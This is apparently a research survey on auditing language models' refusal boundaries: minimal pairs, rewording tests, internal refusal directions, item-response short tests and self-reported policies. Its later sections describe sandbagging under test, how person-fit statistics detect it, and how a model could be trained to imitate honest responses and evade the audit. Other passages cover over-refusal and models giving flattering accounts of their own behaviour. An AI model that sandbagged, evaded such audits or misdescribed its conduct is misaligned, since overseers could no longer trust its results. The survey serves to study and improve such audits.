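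The auditor therefore can't label the two requests in this pair without knowing the deployment and whether the policy gives any weight to claims that the model can't check. The auditor can then test three versions of the request: one with no explanation, one with the process server's explanation and one with an irrelevant personal detail. If the policy accepts the explanation, the model should answer only the version that includes it. If the policy ignores such claims, the model should refuse all three. The irrelevant detail is there to catch a model that changes its answer whenever users describe themselves.

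Some models react to personal details that should make no difference. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 models to take on one of 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability, then gave them harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text is. On the offensiveness task, Gemma2-9B refused 13.18% of requests with a persona and almost none without. Averaged across models, refusal rates ranged from 4.24% for an able-bodied persona to 14.67% for a Black one.

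The effect was far from universal. Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B almost never refused, with or without a persona, and Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the choice of model and task matters more than the persona. Their prompts also described the role the model should play, which is not quite the same as a user saying who they are.

### When rewording changes the answer

A small set of pairs can describe a model's boundary only if a few features determine what the model refuses. One way to test this is to reword a request without changing its meaning, which reverses the logic of a minimal pair. If the relevant features stay the same, the model should respond the same way.

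The models in the XSTest study often failed this standard. Röttger and colleagues suspect that the models relied on crude rules, such as refusing whenever a prompt mentions killing. But a list of forbidden words doesn't explain all of their results. Llama 2 without a system prompt explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft, yet refused to help a user beat their partner at checkers. Mistral with a safety prompt refused to justify discrimination against Romani people but justified it against disabled people.

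Newer models appear steadier. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 against claims in their system cards, the documents in which companies describe a model's behaviour and risks. The two models refused 94 and 93 of the 97 original harmful requests. A program then generated 1,836 variants of these requests by swapping synonyms, adding or deleting adjectives, paraphrasing, changing "I" to "they", or replacing one social group with another.

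A majority vote of three judge models flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with the reworded version. Three people checked each case. In 159, the rewording had changed what was requested, and in many others the response gave no real help. Only 19 cases (6.1%) had both a request that was still harmful and a response that complied. The two models' results include about 3,400 reworded versions of requests they had refused, so the confirmed rate is roughly one in 180. The true rate could be higher, because people checked only the flagged cases.

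The false alarms also suggest that the models respond to meaning. In a separate sample of 150 reworded requests, 89% kept the original harmful intent, but only 28% of the 312 flagged cases clearly did. The models were therefore far more likely to answer, correctly, when the rewording had removed the harmful intent.

According to Moshood and colleagues, the 19 confirmed cases still contradict six of the nine claims the test could address. That count depends on how one reads the claims. One of the six comes from a discussion of Claude Opus 4.8's results on a bias benchmark, and includes the statement that its behaviour there does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs. Moshood and colleagues treat it as a general promise, which a single response listing ethnic slurs would break. Someone who reads it as a summary of the benchmark results would not count that response as a contradiction. The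 three annotators agreed only moderately on which claims a change from refusal to compliance would count against, scoring 0.457 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The test is also one-sided because Moshood and colleagues did not reword harmless requests to see whether the models began refusing them. A model that refused everything would have passed with no counterexamples.

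### One internal direction or many

Researchers who have a model's parameters can look inside it for the features behind its refusals. A language model represents each request it processes as long lists of numbers. Subtracting the average list for answered requests from the average list for refused ones gives a direction in the space of these numbers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that removing one such direction could stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and that strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones.

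Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether all refusals use the same direction. They computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, including requests for help with crimes, questions too vague to answer and questions that treat the model as a person. The directions were clearly different, with similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

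However, strengthening almost any of these directions had the same effect. In Gemma-2-9B, each of the 11 raised refusal rates above 90% for both harmful and harmless prompts. The directions differed in the style of refusal they produced, such as a moral objection or a reminder that the model has no body. The other two models had exceptions. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete questions left both refusal rates near 50%, where they had started.

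The directions differed more when they were removed. Removing any one of them stopped at most 14.1% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, while removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of prompt together stopped 81.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core but also have more specialised features for particular subjects and styles.

A single internal direction could control refusals even if the model's decision depends on many features of a request. For example, a model could add up a thousand weighted features and refuse when the total is high enough. Because the total is a single number, one direction could represent it, and researchers could make the model refuse more or less often by changing it. An auditor who sends requests would still have to work out a thousand weights.

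In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) investigated what influences a model's decision to refuse, using matched pairs of requests that lead the model to opposite moral judgements. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the model's internal activity from one request into its processing of the other and measured how far this moved the model towards refusing.

In OLMo-3, the study's main model, copying 16 directions related to moral content produced 66% of the effect that copying everything had on moral judgement, but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single direction for harmfulness produced 33% of the full effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm and make little use of the model's broader moral knowledge. That may be right, but the harmfulness direction leaves about two thirds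 of the effect on refusal unexplained. The result is based on 42 pairs, and a confidence interval for one measure of the gap between refusal and judgement includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in one test, so there was little refusal behaviour to explain.

The result was different in Llama-3.1-8B, where copying moral content had 85% of the full effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, while the harmfulness direction alone had 59% of the effect on refusal. The evidence for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. If these differences hold up in larger samples, auditors can't assume that a list of features that predicts one model's refusals will predict another's.

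None of the studies described here chose its probes by calculating a teaching set or a teaching dimension. The calculation would need a list of features that people can apply consistently and some evidence that the model's refusals depend on little else. A narrow policy, such as the one on political persuasion, would be a reasonable place to try it. An auditor could label a few hundred political requests for features such as whether they ask for persuasion, name a target audience or take the form of a command, and then check whether those labels predict what the model refuses. If they do, the auditor can calculate a short test from the feature list and use the 1,539 held-out pairs to see what it misses.

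## Short tests chosen from item statistics

An auditor who cannot list the features behind a model's refusals can start from records of how other models responded to the same requests. A request helps show how strict a new model is if strict models refuse it and lenient ones answer it, but not if every known model refuses it. Exam designers have used such records for decades to shorten tests. Their method, item response theory, gives each question, or item, its own statistics. For a language model, each item is a request, and the model passes by refusing a request labeled harmful in the benchmark or answering one labeled harmless.

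### Difficulty, discrimination and information

The two-parameter model gives each language model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$, and each item $j$ a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability that the model passes the item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes with probability one half. Discrimination sets how sharply that probability rises with ability. If all the items are harmful requests, ability means strictness, and the mildest requests are the most difficult items because only the strictest models refuse them. With very high discrimination, each model would refuse every request above some level of severity, as on the ladder of 1,023 requests. With lower discrimination, the probability of refusal rises more gradually with severity.

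This is a strong assumption about which models are possible. The candidate class has one member for each value of $\theta$, so a single number determines everything a model does on the benchmark, apart from chance.

The amount that one response reveals about a model's ability is the item's Fisher information,

$$I = a^2P(1-P).$$

An item with $a = 2$ has information $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.0$ for a model that passes it half the time, but only $4 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.19$ for a model that passes it 95% of the time. An auditor would need more than five items that a model passes 95% of the time to learn as much as from one that it passes half the time. The best item for a model is therefore close to that model's boundary.

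When answers vary, requests near the boundary take hundreds of repeats to classify. An ability test doesn't need those repeats because it uses each response to adjust the estimate of $\theta$ slightly, without classifying individual requests. Before any probes, abilities are usually assumed to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After a set of probes, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{1+\sum I}$, where $\sum I$ is the total information from the items. Ten items with information 1.0 each reduce it to 0.30, while ten with information 0.19 each reduce it only to 0.59.

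### Fixed and adaptive tests

Any such test starts with calibration, in which researchers run many models on the full benchmark and estimate the models' abilities together with the items' difficulties and discriminations. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that there are often few models relative to the number of items, which makes the item statistics unreliable. For example, if an item happens to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly, a steeper curve always fits it better, so its estimated discrimination grows without limit.

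Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this problem while calibrating eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. They split the models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated those items' discrimination in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

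After calibration, researchers can choose a fixed test that every new model takes. The simplest way is to take the items with the highest total information over the calibration models, but these may all measure the same narrow range of ability. A better way is to build the test one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of hostile conversations. With 51 items per test, the correlation between the test's ranking of unseen models and the full benchmark's ranking was 0.68 for the first method and 0.87 for the second.

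An adaptive test chooses different items for each model. Spagliardi and colleagues took their procedure from *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), which applied it to tests of capability:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0.
2. Send the unused item that has the most information at the current estimate.
3. Update the estimate using all the responses so far.
4. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

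Suppose items with $a = 2$ are available at every difficulty. The first item has difficulty 0. If the model passes, the estimate rises to 0.52, so the second item has difficulty 0.52. If the model fails that one, the estimate falls to 0.17. The procedure resembles binary search on the ladder, but no single response eliminates half the range.

### How much the tests save

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first asked how many abilities their eight benchmarks measure. Using the 134 models with complete scores, they found that one underlying factor explains 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explain 69% and three explain 77%. They then built a fixed 25-item test for each of the three factors and tried these tests on models left out of the calibration. For comparison, they drew random sets of 25 items from the same benchmarks in the same proportions.

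| Factor | Benchmarks | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

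The chosen items reduce the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness, but by only 3% for contextual harm. The 75 items make up less than 2% of the suite, though picking 75 items at random would achieve most of the same reduction in testing.

The third factor is less certain than the first two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted all the items at once, a two-factor model scored best on one standard criterion, and they regard only "at least two" as firmly established. The factors also correspond to the scoring methods. Language models score all four benchmarks in the first row, smaller trained programs score the two in the second, and phrase matching is used for both in the third. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, so its grouping with TruthfulQA is odd unless the scoring methods explain part of the pattern.

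Adaptive tests improve most on random selection when they are very short. With about ten items, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. At 25 items the reduction was 4% to 21%, and by 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. For a combined score over the whole suite, random selection needed about 55 items to match 25 adaptive ones.

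Spagliardi and colleagues repeatedly held out ten models and looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking of them correlated at 0.90 or higher with the full benchmark's ranking.

| Benchmark | Items | Models | Length of adaptive test | Correlation, adaptive | Correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 82 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 77 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
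| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 77 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 29 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 77 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 29 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

Using six requests instead of 5,694 makes the test far shorter, but a correlation of 0.90 over ten models is a loose standard. The correlation would still be 0.94 if every model swapped places with a neighbour in the ranking, and 0.93 if the test ranked the safest model fourth and kept the rest in order.

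On AIR-Bench, random choice had nearly caught up with the adaptive test by 38 items (0.93 against 0.94). Spagliardi and colleagues explain that the benchmark has only a few highly discriminating items. The adaptive test soon uses them up, and a larger random sample includes some of them by chance.

Choosing items adaptively was no better than choosing them at random on HarmBench and worse on SafetyBench, where about 556 random items were enough to reach 0.90. Calibration may explain the SafetyBench result, since ten of the 29 models were held out and the statistics for 11,435 items rested on the other 19. SafetyBench and WMDP are multiple-choice tests, so neither measures refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got a better result on HarmBench, possibly because they had more than twice as many models or because they measured errors in the score instead of the ranking.

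### Models unlike the earlier ones

Both safety studies held out models at random, so a held-out model usually had close relatives in the calibration set. Of the 192 models, 36 are from Alibaba's Qwen team. An auditor's new model may have no close relatives in the set, and Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item statistics depend on the models used to estimate them.

*tinyBenchmarks*, by Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, found that 100 chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice capability benchmark with about 14,000 questions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, later compared 11 ways of estimating a score from 50 items across 19 benchmarks and found that careful selection mattered little. One of the best methods picked items at random and used a regression, fitted to earlier models, to predict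 the full score. Its average error was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the best method based on item response theory and 4.8 for a plain average of random items.

Zhang and colleagues then calibrated on the weaker half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%. The regression's error rose to 13.6 points. The item response method's error rose to 4.7, so it lost its advantage over the plain average, which had an error of 4.6 and uses no earlier models. Only one method still beat the plain average overall, reducing the error by about 13%. It uses earlier models to predict the responses to unsent items, then corrects the predictions using the new model's responses.

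Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough*, similarly found that selection methods that learn from past records did worse than random choice when the test models were newer than the calibration models or came from other families. But because models tend to fail the same items, a random set that happens to be too easy is too easy for all of them. To address this, they draw 128 random sets, score five reference models on a larger pool of items and keep the set on which those models' scores come closest to their scores on the pool. When they built the set using older models and tested it on newer ones, this method reduced the average error from 2.01 to 1.73 points.

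Random items are the safer choice for a first audit of an unfamiliar model. Item statistics are more useful for tracking new versions of a familiar model, which is also when an auditor is likely to need many short tests.

### What a position on a scale leaves out

Even an accurate ability test leaves most of the refusal boundary unknown. AIR-Bench sorts its requests into 314 risk categories, so a six-item test reveals almost nothing about which categories a model refuses. In the running example, a model that lists features 1, 2 and 3 and one that lists features 5, 7 and 8 each refuse 32 of the 256 combinations. A test of overall strictness would give them the same score, although the second model refuses long stories set in real places and explains how to poison people.

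The selection also discards requests that matter for safety. Both studies removed items on which the models differed little or not at all, because such items cannot help to rank them. If every known model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the selection drops that request, and a new model that answers it could still rank well. An auditor who wants to catch such a model has to add these requests by hand.

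### Strictness and the two kinds of error

The refusal-strictness factor implies a trade-off between harmful compliance and over-refusal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with their ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 models and found a correlation of only −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. A trade-off would make both figures strongly negative, so the studies appear to conflict.

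One unusual model, Airavata, accounts for part of the gap. Across the 22 models in the audit's full results for OR-Bench, the correlation is −0.02. Without Airavata, which has high rates of both errors, it is −0.38. The rank correlation, which limits the influence of any one model, is −0.32 with Airavata included. With so few models, a true correlation near −0.7 would not be surprising.

The choice of harmless prompts probably matters as well. Al Hasan and Biswas used all of OR-Bench, where 19 of the 22 models refuse fewer than 10% of the harmless prompts, which leaves little variation to correlate. Differences in strictness can show more clearly on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts leading models had refused. Any toxic prompts mislabelled as harmless in OR-Bench-Hard would also exaggerate the trade-off, because a strict model that rightly refuses them would appear to over-refuse.

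Al Hasan and Biswas count either a refusal or a safe answer as a pass, whereas the harmful benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used generally count only a refusal.

Finally, the correlation depends on how the models in the sample differ. Suppose each model judges how dangerous a request is and refuses above some threshold. If the models differ only in their thresholds, the stricter ones make fewer errors on harmful requests and more on harmless ones, which makes the correlation negative. If they differ in how well they judge danger, the poor judges make more errors of both kinds, which pushes the correlation in the positive direction. In a sample with both differences, the two effects can cancel and leave no correlation.

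Joad and colleagues strengthened a refusal direction inside a single model, which came close to changing only its threshold for refusing. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts was widest at intermediate strengths and closed again as the model began refusing nearly everything.

Auditors should therefore be careful about combining the two errors in one score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that 25 adaptive items recover the ranking on a plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with a correlation of 0.79. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, the correlation rose to 0.96, because all three parts then measured strictness. But the reversed average is a worse measure of safety because it gives credit for refusing harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything would get the highest possible score.

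### Recognising a known model

Short tests work very well for identifying which of several known models an auditor is querying. For example, a company might claim that a service uses one model but secretly run a cheaper one. The candidate class is then a finite list of models whose responses are already on record.

According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a 40-item ability test can separate 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among their 134 models. They count a pair as separated if the test can tell the two models apart on at least one of the eight benchmarks. An auditor who knows which two models to compare can pick the right benchmark in advance, but one who doesn't might have to try all eight, which would take 320 probes.

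The test fails on 41 pairs, 24 of which are versions or sizes of a model from the same company. The models in these pairs have similar totals but pass different requests. They typically differ on 1,052 items, and every pair in the whole set differs on at least 284. If models always repeated their answers, one well-chosen request would separate any two of them. Picking one model out of 134 would take at least eight probes, by the same counting argument as for the feature lists.

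A model's answers to the same request can vary, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a longer "fingerprint". They sent 500 selected requests to each of 16 services and matched each service to the recorded model that agreed with it most often. This identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method also did not separate two catalogue entries that appeared to be the same model, because they disagreed with each other on fewer items (8.0% to 9.4%) than they did with their own earlier responses (10.0% to 10.2%).

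The amount of ordinary variation depends on the judge. On Do-Not-Answer, results from the same service differed on a median of 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, which uses a similarity score with a cut-off, the median was 25%. One service's results differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared this with a baseline of 2.0%, obtained by resampling, and concluded that the service's behaviour had changed. The evidence for a change looks weaker when the 33.6% is compared with the 25% median.

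A fingerprint can only match a service to a model that has already been recorded. If the service runs any other model, the closest match will be wrong, and the auditor has to notice that it is not very close.

### Models that behave differently under test

The same statistics can sometimes expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately changes its behaviour during a test. A sandbagging model does worse than it can on capability tests, and in a refusal audit it would act more cautiously than it does with ordinary users.

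A model that fails easy items and passes difficult ones has an unlikely pattern of responses, even if its total score looks normal. If a model of a given ability passes an easy item with probability 0.95 and a difficult one with probability 0.05, it passes only the easy item with probability $0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.9025$ and only the difficult item with probability $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$. Both patterns score one out of two. Person-fit statistics make this comparison over a whole test by measuring how far the likelihood of the observed pattern falls below what is normal for the model's estimated ability.

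Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench requests. They used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Depending on the run, this instruction covered every request (uniform sandbagging), only the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only requests where a trigger phrase appeared (triggered). The auditor had the item statistics but no record of the model's normal behaviour. The researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

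| Sandbagging | Runs | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 31 | 90% |
| Triggered | 30 | 97% |
| Uniform | 31 | 35% |

Uniform sandbagging is harder to catch because a model that is more cautious about everything looks like an ordinary strict model. An auditor with an older estimate of the model's ability can check for a jump from that estimate. A 40-item ability test flagged 84% of the uniform runs this way, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of sandbagging. This works only if the model was behaving normally at the time of the older estimate. A jump could also come from a legitimate update that made the model stricter.

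A 10% false-alarm rate is high if sandbagging is rare. If one model in 100 sandbags and the test catches 90% of those, about eleven flags in twelve will be false. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the threshold as a choice about how many models that aren't sandbagging to re-examine, so a flag should lead to further tests and not be treated as proof of sandbagging.

These experiments also used models that followed a simple instruction without trying to hide it. Such models can leave obvious traces. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) describes how Llama-3-8B, told to do badly on a multiple-choice test, responded largely by favouring certain answer positions whatever the question. Training can remove such traces. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors who saw only the models' outputs and written reasoning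 failed to detect models trained to underperform under certain conditions.

The auditors in that study did better when they could train the models further, which can restore performance that a model has been holding back. But honest models sometimes improved just as much, which made it hard to tell which models had been sandbagging. The study suggests that it may be more practical to draw out a model's full ability than to detect whether it was hiding any. That requires training the model, which an auditor who can only send requests cannot do.

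Publishing the item statistics makes evasion easier. A developer who has them can calculate how an honest model of any chosen strictness would respond and train a model to imitate those responses during tests. Such a model would pass the person-fit check, and if it had behaved the same way in earlier audits, its estimated ability would not jump either. Like most audits that use a limited set of probes, this one can be manipulated. Keeping the items and their statistics private would make imitation harder, but other auditors could not then reuse the calibration, which takes most of the resources these tests require.

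## Asking the model to describe its own boundary

Tests built from item statistics place a model on a scale but do not reveal its rule for deciding which requests to refuse. An auditor could ask the model for that rule, since one sentence about what it refuses can cover thousands of requests. Learning theorists have calculated how many probes such questions save if the answers are true, but language models' answers are often false.

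A probe yields at most one bit, and many probes yield far less. For example, confirming that a model with a straight-line boundary refuses all 1,000 requests on a circle took 1,000 probes, although the lower bound from the counting argument is only 20. Richer questions can close much of this gap. Some still have yes-or-no answers, but the auditor can choose ones that split the remaining candidates more evenly.

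### Comparing two requests

*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) lets the learner ask which of two examples is closer to the boundary. The preference questions in the driver's test for agents have a similar form.

On the circle, an auditor could start by probing 30 evenly spaced requests. If the model refuses them all, the auditor can find the one nearest the boundary, $q$, with at most 29 comparisons. Let $p$ and $r$ be its neighbours among the 30. Moving from $q$ towards $p$ or $r$ never leads closer to the boundary, so the model must refuse every request inside the angle at $q$ between $p$ and $r$. That angle covers the whole circle except the gaps on either side of $q$, which contain about 65 requests. A second round leaves only a few of these undecided, so the auditor needs about 120 queries instead of 1,000. Kane and colleagues choose the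 30 at random and prove that, for $n$ requests anywhere on a plane, the expected number of queries grows as $\log n$.

With three or more scales, the advantage of comparisons can disappear, because some sets of $n$ requests take on the order of $n$ queries even with them. The advantage returns if no request is too close to the boundary, or if each request has a short description. For rules that add up weights for $N$ yes/no features, about $N^2$ queries (ignoring logarithmic factors) are enough to classify all $2^N$ combinations.

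Each comparison requires knowing which of two requests the model refuses less often. An auditor could estimate this by sending each request repeatedly, but telling a refusal rate of 99.9% from one of 99% takes hundreds of repeats. The auditor could instead ask the model to compare the two requests.

### Asking about a whole region

*Active Learning with Simple Questions* (Kontonis, Ma and Tzamos, 2024) studies questions such as whether the model refuses everything in a region. If requests are points on a plane, two lines can always divide them into four regions with about a quarter of the requests in each. The model's boundary is a third line, which can cross each of the other two only once, so it enters at most three regions and leaves at least one entirely on one side. For each region, the auditor asks whether the model refuses everything and whether it answers everything. These eight questions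 settle at least a quarter of the requests. Repeating the process on the remaining requests and probing the last 33 one at a time settles all 1,000 in at most 129 queries.

Region questions help even more with hidden exceptions. In the running example, confirming that the model follows the policy without exception took 256 probes. Two region questions would be enough: does the model refuse every request with features 1, 2 and 3, and does it answer every other request? But the auditor has to trust the answers, because confirming a "yes" requires probing the whole region, although one probe can refute it.

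### The nearest request with a different response

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would change the model's decision. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove that one such explanation is enough to audit a linear classifier for sensitivity to a particular feature. A classifier is sensitive to a feature if two inputs that differ only in that feature can receive different labels. The auditor sends inputs to a data scientist, who holds the model and returns a label and an explanation for each. In this setting, the features can take any real values, and the counterfactual is the closest input, in straight-line distance, that the model labels differently.

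The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, so the change in each feature is proportional to that feature's weight. Suppose a model scores requests on danger, detail and the user's stated credentials, and refuses when three times the danger plus four times the detail exceeds 32. The auditor sends a request with scores (7, 9, 2), and the model refuses. The nearest request it would answer has scores (4, 5, 2). The difference is (3, 4, 0), so credentials have no effect. Without explanations, learning a linear classifier with $d$ features to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries.

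The geometric argument does not apply to yes/no features, but a counterfactual can still replace several probes. In the running example, the auditor could send a request with none of the eight features. If the model refuses, its list is empty. If it answers, the nearest request that it would refuse has exactly the features on its list, so one counterfactual can replace the eight-probe discovery test.

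Yadav and colleagues assume truthful explanations for their theorem, but also consider what happens when that assumption fails. If the data scientist answers every query using a model other than the real one, the auditor cannot detect it, and they suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations are false, the auditor can query the supposed counterfactual to check that its label differs. It is harder to check that no closer counterfactual exists. The auditor can sample inputs closer to the original, move to any that has a different label, and repeat, but this gives only an estimate and takes many queries instead of one.

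Language models are poor at identifying what changes to an input would change their own predictions, even when they have no apparent reason to mislead. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, and mapped each model's boundary by querying every combination of features. When asked what would change their prediction, the models usually gave a valid answer, but the change was larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid answer, but on the heart disease task its changes exceeded the smallest valid one by half the span of the data. When asked for the smallest change, the models mostly gave one too small to alter the prediction, and the share of valid answers on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact minimum more than 32% of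 the time on any task. An auditor who applied the one-query method to such answers would often get the wrong result.

### Predicting refusals one at a time

Predicting its response to a specific request may be easier for a model than describing its boundary. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested such predictions with 300 base requests on ten sensitive topics, each in three wordings. The requests covered five levels of harm, from clearly safe educational questions to clearly harmful requests. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse, then received the same request in a fresh conversation.

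Claude Sonnet 4 correctly predicted whether it would refuse for 91.0% of borderline requests (level 3), 79.3% of likely harmful ones (level 4) and about 99% of the other three levels combined. At level 3, it did worse than a constant guess, because the reported refusal rate was 0.3% and always predicting an answer would have been right 99.7% of the time. At level 4, where the refusal rate was 57%, its predictions were much more accurate than a constant guess. In 60 of its 63 errors, Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then answered.

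The next table groups requests by how often each model actually refused them.

| Refusal rate | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–40% | 75.0% | 77.8% | 66.0% | 55.6% |
| 60–80% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |
| 80–100% | 100% | 96.5% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| All requests | 93.0% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

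Each request had three wordings, so the middle rows mostly contain requests that the model refused once or twice. A constant guess would be right about 67% of the time on these requests. GPT-5.2 did no better, and Llama did worse in one row. Three responses also cannot produce a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, so finding almost no requests in that range is not good evidence for Gondil's conclusion that real ambiguity is rare.

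The results also depend on what counts as a refusal. GPT-5.2's accuracy drops from 88.9% to 56.8% if only full refusals count.

Even if a model could predict its own refusals perfectly, its predictions would not shorten an ordinary audit, because asking whether it would refuse a request takes one query, the same as sending the request. Predictions could save effort when the real test takes a long time, as with an agent that works for hours. For refusals, they would save effort only if a single statement covered many requests.

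### Stated policies and actual refusals

In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models five questions about their policy on each of 45 categories of harm, including when they would make exceptions and whether fictional or professional framing would matter. A judge model then classified the stated rules. Under an "absolute" rule, the model refuses everything in the category. An "opaque" rule is too vague to test, or missing because the model declined to describe it. Mittal compared the rules with 47,496 responses to benchmark prompts. The consistency score is the share of prompts on which a model followed its stated rule, averaged over categories.

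| Model | Absolute rules | Opaque rules | Consistency | Refuses original harmful prompts | Refuses reworded versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

The four models stated the same type of rule for only five of the 45 categories (11%). Mittal counted 14,072 violations. In 82% of them, a model had claimed to refuse every request in a category and then answered one.

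Several features of the method probably exaggerate the gap. Reworded prompts outnumber the originals by twenty to one, so they dominate the scores. A substantive response counts as an answer if it contains none of 48 refusal phrases. Mittal's example phrases are in English, but some rewordings are in other languages, so a refusal in Chinese might count as an answer.

Some prompts also fit their categories badly. All four models' stated policy was to refuse every request for "Dangerous advice: animal poisoning", but one prompt in that category is a request for a list of endangered fish and how to catch them. Answering it would not clearly contradict that policy.

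The high score for o4-mini should also be interpreted with caution. The model refused 100% of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts, and Mittal counted requests blocked by the provider's filter as refusals. A model would get a perfect consistency score if its stated policy were to refuse everything and it did so.

Stated rules and behavior still differ on the original prompts. Llama stated absolute rules for 80% of the categories but refused only 56% of the original harmful prompts. DeepSeek said it would always refuse religious proselytizing, then wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism. The post is harmless, so the stated rule seems to be the mistake. Newer models may be more consistent, since the ones Moshood and colleagues tested rarely complied with reworded harmful requests.

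### Whether the description is about this model

An accurate self-description doesn't show that a model knows itself, because the model could be describing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's pushback), misuse of tools and lying under pressure. Models predicted how often they would show each behaviour in different situations. When they were given only a description of each situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" reached 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the original model's behaviour.

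Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Gondil did not compare the results with an outside predictor, so the high accuracy on clear-cut requests could also come from general knowledge of what assistants refuse.

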